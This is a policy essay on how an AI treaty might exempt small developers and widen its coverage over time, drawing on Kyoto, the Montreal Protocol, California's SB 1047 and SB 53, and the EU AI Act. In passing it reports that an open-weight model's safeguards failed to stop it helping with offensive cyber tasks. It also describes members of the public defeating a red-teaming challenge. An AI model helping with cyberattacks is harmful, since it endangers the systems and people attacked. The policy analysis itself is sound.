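A compute threshold that covers two or three companies leaves most other developers with little reason to fight the rules, which is the usual political case for exempting small firms. But an exemption can also reduce support for an agreement. How much depends on whether the agreement exempts small firms in every party state or exempts whole countries, including their largest firms. Governments have tried both. Exempting small firms has caused fairly little trouble, while the Kyoto Protocol's exemption for developing countries helped keep the United States out.

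### What an exemption offers

Compliance costs are the simplest reason to exempt small firms. If every developer had to spend $2 million a year to write a safety framework, test its models and report the results, a company with revenue of $8 billion would spend 0.025 percent of it. A company with revenue of $5 million would spend 40 percent, so it would have to fight the rules, move away or close. The European Union found a similar but smaller disparity when it considered making small ships report their emissions. The argument is weaker when a duty is cheap for everyone, such as filing a short form to register a training run.

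An exemption also reduces the number of opponents, although the ones it removes may be the weakest. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few members with a lot at stake organize more easily than many members with a little each. Halden, unlike Pipit, can afford a team of lobbyists. But Pipit is a more sympathetic victim, so a large company that dislikes a bill can talk about how it would hurt start-ups. An exemption weakens that argument only if the start-ups believe the bill won't affect them indirectly.

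Inspectors can look at each developer more closely when an agreement covers fewer of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a threshold covering more and more developers would distract regulators from the most serious risks while the government has few technical experts. A regulator with 60 inspectors could assign six to each of ten developers, but with 300 developers it would have only one inspector for every five. The regulator would still need a way to check that exempt developers are as small as they claim, which the IAEA lacked for small holdings of nuclear material before 2005.

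An exemption might also reassure governments whose AI industries are young. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) takes its title from a warning by Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere. A government that agrees with Gomez won't want a treaty that could leave it permanently dependent on American or Chinese models. If the treaty exempts small developers, the government can join without slowing its own companies.

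How reassuring the exemption is depends on what happens to a company that outgrows it. If the company only has to publish a safety framework, it can keep growing. But if the agreement bans training above the threshold, Estmark's companies could never train a model as large as the ones Norland's companies trained before the ban, and Estmark might refuse to join for that reason.

### What it can cost

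Covered firms may object that exempt rivals will take their customers. *Who will put on the brakes first?*, an opinion piece in India's Financial Express, argues that safety stops being a competitive disadvantage if every frontier developer faces the same rules. Exempting a rival brings back some of that disadvantage.

The damage is limited if the exemption depends on a firm's size. Pipit can take some of Halden's business, but if it uses the money to train much larger models, it will cross the threshold and have the same duties as Halden. If the agreement instead exempts all of Estmark, Corvane can stay exempt however much it grows, even if it is larger than Halden. Halden therefore has much more reason to campaign against an exemption for Estmark than against one for Pipit. Norland's legislators also have more reason to listen, and may refuse to ratify, because the lost jobs and tax revenue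 would go abroad.

Other critics worry that an exempt developer could train a dangerous model, as Pipit did with its biology data, while the public assumes the law has dealt with such risks. Lowering the threshold would meet this objection, but it would bring back the compliance costs and opposition that the exemption removed.

### Kyoto exempted countries

In 1995 the parties to the UN climate convention agreed to negotiate emission limits for industrialized countries but to add no new commitments for developing ones. They thought this was fair because rich countries had produced most past emissions and could better afford to cut them. The exemption had little to do with how much a country emitted at the time. China was already the world's second-largest emitter of carbon dioxide, and South Korea emitted more than most of the countries that would face limits.

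The US Senate objected before the final negotiations in Kyoto. On 25 July 1997 it passed a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal-mining state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The vote was 95 to 0, with five senators not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). The Senate resolved that the United States should not sign a protocol with new limits for industrialized countries unless it also contained "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries in the same period. The other condition was that the agreement must not seriously harm the American economy, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*. The resolution wasn't binding, but the United States can ratify a treaty only with the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

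The Byrd-Hagel resolution would have allowed China a looser limit than the United States, as long as both limits applied in the same years.

We can't tell from the vote how many senators would have supported a treaty that limited China's emissions. The version of the resolution in the Congressional Record (1997) for 12 June lists job losses, trade disadvantages and higher energy costs among the possible harms. An article in the Congressional Record on the day of the vote criticized the Clinton administration for promising an economic model of the treaty for more than a year and then declining to give a formal estimate. Senators who thought any limit would cost too much and senators who wanted a climate treaty, such as John Kerry, could both oppose the exemption for developing countries, so both groups could vote for the resolution.

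The United States went to Kyoto offering to return its emissions of six greenhouse gases to 1990 levels by 2008–2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. The European Union wanted a 15 percent cut in three gases by 2010. The final protocol required the United States to cut its emissions by 7 percent and set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President Bush rejected it for the two reasons the Senate had given, writing that it exempted 80 percent of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy.

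In *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization that opposed Kyoto, attributes the failure to ratify simply to the protocol's violation of the resolution. This overstates the exemption's role, because many senators would probably have rejected the costs even if China had accepted a limit, but the exemption did make refusing much easier to defend.

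The other parties then struggled to extend the limits to more countries. In Kyoto, China, India and others had opposed a draft article that would have let developing countries accept limits voluntarily, and negotiators dropped it. Belarus later asked for a limit. The parties adopted an amendment in 2006 to give it one, but too few ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

Governments agreed on a second round of emissions limits under the Kyoto Protocol in Doha in 2012, but no large developing country accepted one. China's carbon dioxide emissions had nearly tripled since 1997. Canada had withdrawn from the protocol, complaining that it didn't cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. Japan and Russia declined new limits. The countries that accepted them produced only about 15 percent of the world's emissions, and the amendment that set the limits took effect on 31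 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

The Kyoto Protocol might not have done better without the exemption. Developing countries had insisted on it from the start, and more than 190 parties eventually joined, most of them with no limit to meet. Negotiators probably had to choose between getting China's signature by exempting it from limits and improving the chance of American ratification. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a delay instead of an open-ended exemption, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0 in 1988. But ozone-depleting chemicals were also much cheaper to replace than fossil fuels, so the exemptions explain only part of the difference in the votes.

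### California exempted small firms twice

California's SB 1047 applied mainly to very large models and exempted most small developers. According to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), the State Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 in August 2024; Elon Musk supported it, and Congresswoman Nancy Pelosi criticized it because she feared it would harm innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

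In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), California Governor Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might become just as dangerous. He thought the state had to consider whether to judge systems by their actual risks, whatever they cost to train. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state would have no way to enforce restrictions on how people used AI systems if it had let companies develop those systems unsafely.

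A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue. It does no more about small, specialized models than SB 1047 would have. If the exemption had been his main reason for vetoing SB 1047, he should have had the same objection to SB 53. The two bills differ much more in what they require, as accounts by CSIS and by Ball and Ramakrishnan show.

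| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Financial test | Training cost of at least $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for the heaviest duties only |
| Companies that retrain someone else's large model | Separate test, with a cost of at least $10 million | No separate test |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Must check who their customers are | No duties |
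| Full shutdown of a model | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Mandatory | Optional |
| Legal responsibility for harm | Duty to take reasonable care; the state could sue for damages | No new duty of care; penalties for breaking the law's reporting rules or the developer's own framework |

Newsom also commissioned an expert report after the veto. It came out in June 2025 and emphasized transparency, which became the main purpose of SB 53. The legislature added mandatory outside audits to the bill that July but removed them before the final vote.

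An earlier draft of SB 53 included a provision meant to address Newsom's worry about smaller models. If the state's attorney general found that developers with fewer resources might create a substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the legislature a plan for managing it. He could not have added those developers to the law himself. CSIS thinks the provision might have eased Newsom's worry, but the legislature dropped it, and Newsom signed the bill anyway.

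The shorter list of duties therefore explains more of the change than the scope does. It also won over part of the industry. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support, endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

SB 1047 also suggests that exempting small developers may not satisfy them. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies let anyone download. SB 1047 would have required those companies to be able to shut down a model and, in some cases, modified versions of it. Critics feared that companies would stop releasing models openly, which would have hurt start-ups too small for the bill to cover.

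### The European Union offered small firms help

The EU AI Act gives small firms some relief but no general exemption. The EU counts a firm as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 employees and either at most €50 million in turnover or at most €43 million in assets. These firms can use simpler forms for some documents and get free priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out systems under a regulator's supervision.

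Small and medium-sized firms also face lower maximum fines for many breaches. The usual maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for these firms it is whichever is lower. For a firm with €10 million in turnover, this reduces the maximum from €15 million to €300,000.

The EU AI Act gives small firms less help if they develop the largest models. Under the act's preamble, small firms should have simpler ways to comply with the rules on general-purpose models. But even a start-up with ten employees has the heaviest duties if it trains a large enough model. The separate article on fines for developers of general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024, has no lower maximum for small firms.

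Europe also had a dispute over protecting a young industry. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for developers of general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The start-ups Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had warned that strict rules would stop them from catching up with American companies. CSIS notes that representatives of member governments had been reluctant from the outset to regulate frontier developers.

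The compromise that December reserved the heavier duties mainly for developers above the act's compute threshold. Neither start-up was thought to have trained a model that large, and all three governments eventually accepted the act. This is probably the best evidence from AI law that a size threshold can win over governments with young industries. But the threshold wasn't the only concession, because negotiators also worded the heavier duties broadly and left the details to a voluntary code of practice. Mistral soon crossed the threshold, with Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate.

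### What companies said about scope in 2026

Large AI companies do not always object to rules that exempt smaller rivals. Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulation aimed at the small class of most powerful models, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). These companies compete mainly with one another, so a rule that covers all of them puts none of them at much of a disadvantage.

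They disagree more about what the rules should require. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) finds that Anthropic wants a government agency able to block a dangerous release. Google would have developers certify a model themselves before release if it is "significantly more capable", a test that depends on the size of the improvement as well as the size of the company. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects review before release and fears that with even a month's delay the United States could lose its lead to foreign rivals, whom an American law might not reach.

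Critics think the leading companies support regulation because it would hold back newcomers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford to comply with the rules that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants. It quotes his call to regulate all American frontier companies, which he prefers because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". An exemption partly answers this criticism, since a newcomer would have no duties until it trained a very large model. If the only test were compute, though, the exemption would do little for Tern, the invented start-up with a large model and hardly any revenue.

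Cohere's complaint is harder to settle with an exemption. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026), Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few dominant companies write them. He compares their plans with a 1975 decision by American financial regulators to designate three firms as recognized credit-rating agencies. The regulators published no criteria for other firms to qualify, and by his account there were still only three recognized agencies 25 years later. A newcomer to AI could likewise find that established companies had shaped the tests and chosen the evaluators long before it grew large enough to need testing.

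Gomez calls the result a "state-sanctioned cartel" (BetaKit, *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez says Canada could become a data centre superpower*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, because Cohere competes with the companies he criticizes. But he also told an investment summit in Toronto that the solutions should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry, and that countries should coordinate globally (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). To win over a company like Cohere, negotiators may need to give smaller developers a say in the standards as well as an exemption from them.

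The leading companies may be less willing to accept exemptions for small developers as the proposed duties become more expensive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in late November, suggests legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. A speed limit could cost a company much more than publishing a safety framework. Amodei is willing to slow American companies together, but not to let Chinese companies overtake them. He combines the speed limits with international coordination and continued export controls on China, and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

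### From domestic laws to a treaty

The AI evidence comes from domestic laws and EU law. California's law needed majorities in two chambers and the governor's signature. A treaty needs the consent of every country it binds, and in the United States that takes 67 Senate votes if all 100 senators vote. The EU negotiations were more like treaty negotiations because 27 governments took part, but EU governments can outvote a reluctant minority, and EU courts can enforce the result.

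These laws are still useful evidence of how companies might react to a treaty, because the same companies would lobby the governments negotiating it. Large developers have accepted rules that exempt small ones, at least where the rules mainly require plans, tests and reports. Nobody has tried the same exemption with a ban on training. The laws also provide no evidence that companies or legislators would accept an exemption for a whole country with strong developers, and the Kyoto Protocol, which is a better guide on that point, suggests they wouldn't.

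CORSIA is a partial exception, since it exempts many small and poor states without the opposition that Kyoto's exemptions caused. But most of those states have little aviation, and the scheme exempts all airlines on a route if the country at either end is outside it. Exempting a state with no frontier developers from an AI agreement would probably be just as uncontroversial, but exempting China or the United States would not be.

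Negotiators could exempt Chinese developers by accident. If Epoch AI's incomplete public list were accurate, a treaty with a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would put duties on two American developers and no Chinese ones. Even though the same threshold would apply to everybody, US senators could then object that the treaty exempted China, as the Senate objected in 1997 to climate agreements that exempted developing countries.

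Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would cover training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. It would also cover many smaller developers, including some in the states that an exemption was supposed to reassure. The two governments could instead start with a list of developers from both countries and agree on a common threshold later. A list would be easy to defend in the Senate, but the governments would have to update it whenever a new company caught up.

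## How coverage widens after the first phase

A compute threshold goes out of date just as a list of developers does. Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so each year they need less compute to train a model as capable as last year's. A threshold that covers every dangerous model when a treaty takes effect may miss some new ones a few years later.

### How long a threshold lasts

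Let C be the compute that went into a leading model, T the threshold, and g the yearly efficiency gain, meaning the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. After t years, a developer needs C ÷ gᵗ to match the leading model. Setting this equal to T gives the time until someone can match it without crossing the threshold:

t = ln(C/T) ÷ ln(g)

If C is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and T is 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold, then C/T is 50 and its natural logarithm is 3.91. This makes t about 3.6 years if g is 3, 2.2 years if g is 6, and 1.0 years if g is 60. The table gives t for other thresholds.

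| Threshold (FLOP) | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (California, New York, Illinois) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 10²⁵ (European Union) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁴ (ban proposed by Scher and colleagues) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Setting the threshold ten times lower adds about two years if g is 3, but only seven months if g is 60. Pipit Labs, the small invented developer, trains with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the same formula, if g is 6, Pipit could in 2.8 years match the model that Halden AI trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, without buying more chips.

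### How fast training gets cheaper

The estimate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and considers only pretraining.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. It uses 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own fixed training method, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points on average. The best models were also gaining 0.297 points a year that extra compute couldn't explain, so the yearly efficiency gain is e raised to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6. This estimate depends heavily on which Llama family is used to measure the effect of compute.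 Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the least compute used to reach a given level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average across levels is a factor of about 60 a year, and the median is 16. These numbers are fragile because the rates at individual levels run from 2 to almost 30,000 a year in the full version of the paper, and some rest on only two or three models. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, explained the high average. Removing them lowers the average to 44 and leaves the median at 16. The author's own forecast for the following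 year is about 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

MIRI's figure measures how quickly followers catch up, which is the right quantity for judging a threshold. Followers have an advantage over the first developer because they can train on the leading model's outputs, so their speed depends partly on the leaders. If an agreement stopped a leader such as Halden from releasing its best model, a follower such as Pipit could not train on that model's outputs.

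Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of g for pretraining that run from 1.1 to 300. It also gives a best guess of 10 for all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. If g is between 2 and 50, the EU's threshold would stay ahead of the example model for between one and six years. That range is too wide for a reliable timetable, but it makes a threshold that lasts for decades look very unlikely.

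The formula also treats g as constant, and it probably isn't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains it measures to changes that help more as training runs get larger. According to Epoch AI, one of the paper's experiments found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds at larger scales, a developer far below a threshold benefits less from new methods than the leaders do, and a treaty that capped compute would also slow efficiency gains. Both effects would help a treaty, but the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10²³.

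Efficiency can also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. AI systems may themselves speed up the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a feedback loop in which better AI accelerates AI research without more chips or human researchers. The acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. If such a loop began, g would rise year after year and the times in the table would be too long.

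### Open models and crowded thresholds

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, show more directly how quickly capabilities spread. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of general capability. It had earlier estimated three months.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. It was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by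 a wide margin*, but its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with them.

These lags may be underestimates, since developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even so, eight months is less time than most treaties take to enter into force.

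The makers of these models don't have to stay below any threshold, so their lag can be much shorter than the times in the table. The leading makers in these tests, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are all Chinese. A founding group that included China could therefore impose duties on them in the first phase if it set the threshold low enough.

As smaller models become more capable, a fixed compute threshold also covers more large ones. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10²⁶. In May 2026, Epoch's public list had about 18 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 3 above 10²⁶, though it probably misses many.

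Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which suits a regulator with a small staff. But because it rises as the largest training runs grow, it would exempt increasingly capable models each year, even as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

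### What governments could lose by waiting

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of MIRI asks whether governments that decide later to restrain AI will still be able to. He describes 15 developments that could make a treaty like the one by Scher and colleagues much harder or impossible. For example, governments might lose track of chips, or efficiency gains might make the treaty's threshold useless. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including efficiency gains and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers four others reversible, such as a refusal to accept international inspections.

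Barnett's main concern is that a model's training is much easier to control than its use. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The files of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a rival government that no copies remained. A treaty that came too late would have to monitor small groups of chips everywhere, instead of training runs in a few large data centres.

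Efficiency gains also shrink the chip clusters that inspectors can ignore. With g at 3, the limit of 16 H100 chips that Scher and colleagues propose would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three to provide the same assurance. A government can't keep lowering the limit forever, because it would eventually have to monitor home computers. Both papers therefore call for restrictions on some AI research, though these would be hard to enforce, and Scher and colleagues say they would normally be a bad idea.

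Nobody knows where the points of no return are, so Barnett recommends acting early. The same reasoning could justify almost any precaution against an uncertain danger, and it is more convincing when the measures are cheap. Several of his are fairly cheap, such as having governments record where AI chips are, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power. He accepts that comprehensive monitoring matters less for agreements that rely on reporting or legal liability.

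His argument implies that a register of chips needs to be nearly complete at the start, although duties on developers can phase in over several years. An initially exempt developer can file its first safety report in the fifth year without much harm, but chips that nobody recorded when they were sold may be impossible to find by then.

### The ozone treaty's delay and fund

The Montreal Protocol extended its limits from rich countries to poor ones. Under Article 5, a developing country could delay each control on ozone-depleting chemicals by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main ones per person a year and stayed below that level during the delay.

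The consumption test allowed populous countries high total consumption. At 0.3 kilograms each, China's 1.1 billion people could have used about 330,000 tonnes a year, slightly more than the United States used in 1986. If India had also used its full allowance, the two countries could have undone much of what the founders achieved.

Despite the delay, China and India still hadn't joined when the protocol took effect in 1989. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should help pay for substitutes. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, which uses contributions from richer countries to pay the extra costs that developing countries incur when they switch chemicals. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both the fund and the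 protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties pushed them to join.

Richer countries ended nearly all use of chlorofluorocarbons by 1996. Developing countries froze their use in 1999 and ended it by 2010. They accepted a real deadline, which they never did under the Kyoto Protocol, but richer countries paid for much of the change.

The parties can also tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. If they can't reach consensus on a faster schedule for a chemical already on the list, they can adopt one by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing parties and a majority of the others. The new schedule binds every party, even those that voted against it. The parties have used this procedure repeatedly to bring deadlines forward. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Panels of experts review the science and the available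 substitutes at least every four years.

### A tax threshold that never fell

Amount A, a tax plan negotiated through the OECD, also had a phase-in, but it never reached its first phase. Governments agreed to it in October 2021 alongside the global minimum tax. It would have let countries tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals wherever their customers were, even if the companies had no office there. It would have first applied to groups with worldwide revenue above €20 billion and profits above 10 percent of revenue, or roughly 100 companies. The revenue threshold was to fall to €10 billion if a review, starting seven years after the treaty took effect, found that the system had worked well, including by giving companies certainty about their tax.

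Negotiators published the treaty text in October 2023. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 30 states that together held at least 600 of 999 points, which were based on where the covered companies had their headquarters. The United States had 486 points, which left the other states with 513, too few to bring the treaty into force without it. Governments missed their target of signing by the end of June 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States. The treaty has not taken effect, so the seven years have never begun.

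As with other minimum-participation clauses, one holdout could block the first phase and therefore every later phase. An AI treaty would have a further problem if its timetable started on entry into force. If ratification takes three years and g is 6, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen by a factor of 216 by the time the first phase begins. The treaty would do better to state which capability the threshold is meant to cover and have experts calculate the number of FLOP on the day it takes effect.

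### A schedule for AI

Widening coverage on a date set in advance needs no further consent, but negotiators have to guess how fast training methods will improve. An automatic test avoids that guess if someone can measure the right quantity. A new negotiation can take account of the latest evidence, but it gives every reluctant government another chance to refuse or to demand something in return. The Montreal Protocol used fixed dates to delay controls for some countries, a consumption test to decide which countries qualified for the delay, and votes to speed up the schedule.

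Norland and Sarrow, the two largest invented states, could combine them in a similar way. Suppose they begin by requiring developers to test any model that takes more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and to register any training run above 10²⁴. Each year a panel of technical experts chooses a reference model and works out the least compute that anyone has needed to match it. The panel can see registered developers' records, so it has better data than outside researchers. It would still need to run some of its own experiments, because a developer with an unusually efficient method would have good reason to hide it.

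The testing threshold then falls every January by the factor the panel has measured, g. The treaty limits the automatic change to a factor of ten in any year, so one bad estimate can't suddenly bring hundreds of small companies under the treaty. If g is 6, the threshold falls to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. Pipit becomes a covered developer in the third year. By then the testing threshold is below the original registration threshold, so the registration threshold has to fall as well.

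Errors in the estimate of g compound each year. If the panel reports a g of 3 each year when the true figure is 6, the threshold after three years is eight times too high and Pipit is still exempt. The Montreal Protocol's four-year interval between expert reviews would be far too long, because at a g of 6 the compute needed falls by a factor of about 1,300 in four years.

If both founding governments had to approve each reduction in the threshold, either could block it by doing nothing. If a reduction instead took effect unless both objected, neither could stop it alone. The small council that Scher and colleagues propose could respond quickly when the United States and China agree, but each would have a veto if both had to approve every change.

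No automatic rule can reach Corvane, the large outside developer in Estmark, so the founders can only make Estmark an offer. They could pay for a testing laboratory there, as the ozone fund paid for new equipment. They couldn't offer a ten-year delay, because even with g at 3, the compute needed for a given capability would fall almost 60,000-fold in that time.

States with no large developers could join at the start and accept duties that begin only when one of their companies crosses the threshold. If one does, the commitment becomes harder to keep, and the government may prefer to leave the agreement.

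### Lowering the line and raising it

So far the threshold has only moved down. Finke studies when an agreement should raise its compute limit because developers have learned to build more capable models safely. He imagines gradual increases, with the last one large enough to end the restrictions.

Both adjustments can be right at the same time, because they answer different questions. Lowering the limit keeps the permitted level of capability where it was as methods improve. Raising it permits more capability. If new safety evidence justifies models that would have taken s times as much compute under the old methods, then

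new limit = old limit × s ÷ g

Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and the parties decide after a year that models four times larger would be safe, so s is 4. If g is 6, the new limit is about 6.7 × 10²³. The limit has fallen even though developers may now build more capable models. Politicians would have trouble explaining this, and companies would probably describe it as a tightening.

Keeping the compute limit fixed would also change what an agreement permits, because models would go on improving under it, as Finke accepts. He recommends a first phase of five years. If g stayed at 3, a training run at the limit would by the end of that phase match one that used 243 times as much compute with the old methods, and if g stayed at 6, almost 7,800 times as much. Restrictions on research might slow this down, but otherwise the permitted level of capability would rise a long way without anyone having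 decided that it was safe.

The evidence for raising a limit is also harder to judge than the evidence for lowering it. Finke describes a company that paid testers to try to make its AI system produce harmful output. In about 3,000 hours, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A record without accidents would be weak evidence too, since the most dangerous models wouldn't exist yet. And someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident on purpose.

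Finke proposes that the parties set up an organization at the start to recommend conditions for raising the limit. The limit would take effect before those conditions were settled, whereas the Vienna Convention of 1985, the ozone agreement that preceded the Montreal Protocol, committed states to research and left binding limits until later. The organization's recommendations would need the parties' consent, although Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset might be enough. If the parties can't agree within five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.

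This gives a lot of power to a government that wants to resume training, which can reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. Norland and Sarrow could weaken that tactic by separating the two decisions. The expert panel would measure g and lower the limit automatically. Any increase for safety reasons would need both governments' consent, and the agreement would continue until they gave it. A dispute about safety would then leave the permitted capability roughly unchanged. Either government could still withdraw, but only openly and with notice.

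## How much activity has moved under other partial rules

Unlike a government leaving an agreement, companies and customers can move their business outside its rules without giving notice. Economists have looked for this movement in records of trade, lending and shipping. They have found a lot of it in banking and ship registration, and less than they forecast in heavy industry.

### What a leakage rate counts

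The leakage rate is the increase that rules cause where they don't apply, divided by the decrease they cause where they do. If a carbon price in Norland cuts its steelmakers' emissions by 100 tonnes and raises emissions elsewhere by 15 tonnes, the rate is 15 percent.

Those 15 tonnes can come from different decisions. One steelmaker closes a furnace in Norland and opens one in Estmark, which adds 3 tonnes. Builders in Norland buy more of Estmark's steel, which adds 8. Another steelmaker keeps its furnace in Norland but builds its next one in Estmark, which adds the last 4. The closure makes the news, while the builders' choice shows up only in import figures. The lost investment is the hardest to see because nobody records the furnaces a company might have built.

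The rate can exceed 100 percent if production moves to places where factories emit more per tonne produced. It can also be negative if cleaner technology developed under the carbon price spreads abroad.

### Imports after Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for some countries and not others, so researchers could compare the two groups. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Aichele and Felbermayr (2011) combined trade records for 40 countries and 12 industries from 1995 to 2007 with data on each industry's emissions and suppliers. They used these to estimate how much carbon dioxide an exporting country emitted to make the goods it sold to each partner, including emissions from its power stations.

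Most countries with limits ratified the protocol between 2001 and 2003. From the late 1990s to 2004–2007, the carbon in a country's imports from a partner grew by about 28 percent on average when only the importer had a limit. It grew by 15 percent when both or neither had one, and by about 1 percent when only the exporter did.

That pattern fits leakage, but countries that accepted limits may have differed from the rest in other ways. Aichele and Felbermayr therefore controlled for anything that affected a country's trade with all its partners in a given year, such as a recession or a change in voters' views on the climate. They could then compare, for example, Germany's imports from China with its imports from France. They found that a limit raised the carbon in a country's imports from countries without one by about 8 percent, and the carbon per dollar of those imports by about 3 percent.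 The journal version of *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* gives the same two figures.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 8 percent estimate falls to 3 percent when China and the former communist countries are excluded, and to 2 percent with a method that uses only year-to-year changes. Comparing averages from before and after ratification gives 10 percent.

None of these figures is a leakage rate, because Aichele and Felbermayr didn't estimate how much climate policy cut emissions at home. Suppose a country's imports from countries without limits would have taken 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions to produce, and Kyoto raised this by 8 percent, or 4 million tonnes. The leakage rate would be 10 percent if the country's climate policy cut its own emissions by 40 million tonnes, but 40 percent if it cut them by only 10 million.

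In a later presentation, Felbermayr (2018) reported that Kyoto reduced emissions within countries that had limits but did not affect their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything a country consumes. This would mean that trade cancelled the whole reduction, although the study may have missed a modest change in footprints.

### The European carbon market

The European Union's Emissions Trading System has applied to power stations and heavy industry since 2005. A factory must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and the EU limits the total number of allowances. Industry warned from the start that production would leave Europe.

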